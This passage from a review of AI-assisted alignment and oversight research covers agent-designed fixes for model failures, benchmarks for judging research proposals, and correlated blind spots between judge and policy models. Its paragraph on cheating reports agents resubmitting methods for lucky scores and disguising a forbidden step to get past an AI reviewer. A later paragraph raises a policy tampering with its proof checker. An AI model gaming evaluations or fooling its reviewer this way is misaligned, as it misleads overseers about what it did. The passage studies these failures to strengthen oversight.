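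The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. The researchers combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving some benchmarks and neglecting another. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

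For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate test, agents that tried to improve results on only one benchmark did not find a method that generalised.

The agents also did better than human experts. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. For every failure, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated its score.

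In another experiment, the assistant was slightly less capable than the system it corrected, as recursive reward modelling would require. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had used this audit to choose its data, so the score may overstate the improvement in other situations.

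A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the AI reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued reward more strongly could manipulate the evaluation.

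Researchers had already recognised all ten failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. So their result is good evidence that AI can speed up corrections after someone has noticed a flaw, but it provides little evidence about whether AI would notice the flaw first.

### When success is a matter of judgement

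AI systems do worse when no test can settle what is correct. Research proposals are an example, because nobody can know how good an idea is until someone has tried it. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on proposals with those of experts. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, recognised all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When prompted to be more critical, it did better overall, recognising 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

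*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models on proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, their estimated agreement with other researchers was 53%, barely above chance. It rose to 68% for revised judgements they were confident in. Some disagreements arose only because one person had misread a proposal. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score, and another researcher would agree with an estimated 77% of its labels.

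The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, plus or minus about ten percentage points, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

TASTE is a limited test of assistants because it counts agreement with experts as success, so a model that recognised a flaw all the experts had missed would lose points. It also doesn't test critiques, even though a model that picks the wrong proposal might still point out a weakness that changes an expert's mind.

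### Why the judge and the policy miss the same things

A language model that lacks a fact may get it wrong when writing an answer and miss the error when judging one. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) looked for this link between writing and judging. They inserted errors into good answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve each answer, with and without feedback from a simulated user who explained how to fix the error. It fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it.

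Gemini 3 Flash then had to choose between two answers written by a smaller model, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error by itself, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed the user's feedback.

A more capable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had trouble with the errors that Gemini 3 Flash had needed help to fix. When it compared an answer in which Flash had fixed the error with one in which Flash had not, it preferred the correct answer only 54.6% of the time. Its other verdicts were ties or wrong choices. Yet judges almost always preferred an original answer to its corrupted version when the error was the only difference between them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that judges give too much weight to style. Answers written without feedback contained more changes of tone and format, which may have drawn attention away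 from the remaining error.

These results don't prove that the models share a specific gap in knowledge, because some errors may be harder for everyone, including a judge from an unrelated family of models. Either way, the judge is least reliable on the errors that the policy is least able to avoid.

Models can share blind spots for several reasons. They often learn from much the same text, and many learn from similar human judgements, including evaluators' preference for a confident tone. If one model serves as both policy and judge, it has the same knowledge in both roles. Recognising an error can still be easier than avoiding it, as Saunders and colleagues point out, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. But training then removes the mistakes it catches and leaves the rest.

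Suppose that a policy's outputs contain 100 flaws. The judge can never recognise 30 of them, and catches each of the others 90% of the time. If training removes every flaw that the judge reports, the numbers develop as follows:

| | Flaws in the outputs | Flaws the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 63 |
| After one round | 37 | 6.3 |
| After two rounds | 30.7 | 0.6 |

The judge's count of flaws has fallen by 99%, but the real number has fallen by only 69%. More copies of the same judge would not help, since none can recognise the remaining 30 flaws. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

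A person who has tried to use an answer may have evidence that the model lacks. For example, a user who ran the code and saw it crash knows that it failed, even if they could never have found the bug by reading. In an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, telling Gemini 3 Flash only that its answer contained a problem raised the share of errors it fixed from 86% to 90%. But this helps only with flaws whose effects the user notices.

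### When a program can check the answer

In formal mathematics, a program called a proof checker can test every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so the judge's knowledge and the evaluator's attention don't matter much. The checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, however persuasive the text is and however far the author's abilities exceed the reader's. People only need to make sure that the statement being proved is the one they wanted to prove.

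Someone can still ask for a proof of the wrong statement, such as "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square." The statement is true because no such numbers exist, so a policy could earn full reward for a proof that interests no one. But a person can check a one-line statement far more carefully than a thousand-page proof. People must also keep the policy from tampering with the checker, which Leike and colleagues think requires secure software and hardware rather than more accurate feedback.

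Yang and colleagues say exact checks of this kind are unavailable in areas such as creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks for AI agents. They are partly available for software, because a program can be proved correct, but only against what someone has specified. A proof that a robot's control program always gets the box across the room would not show what happens to the vase unless the statement being proved mentioned it.
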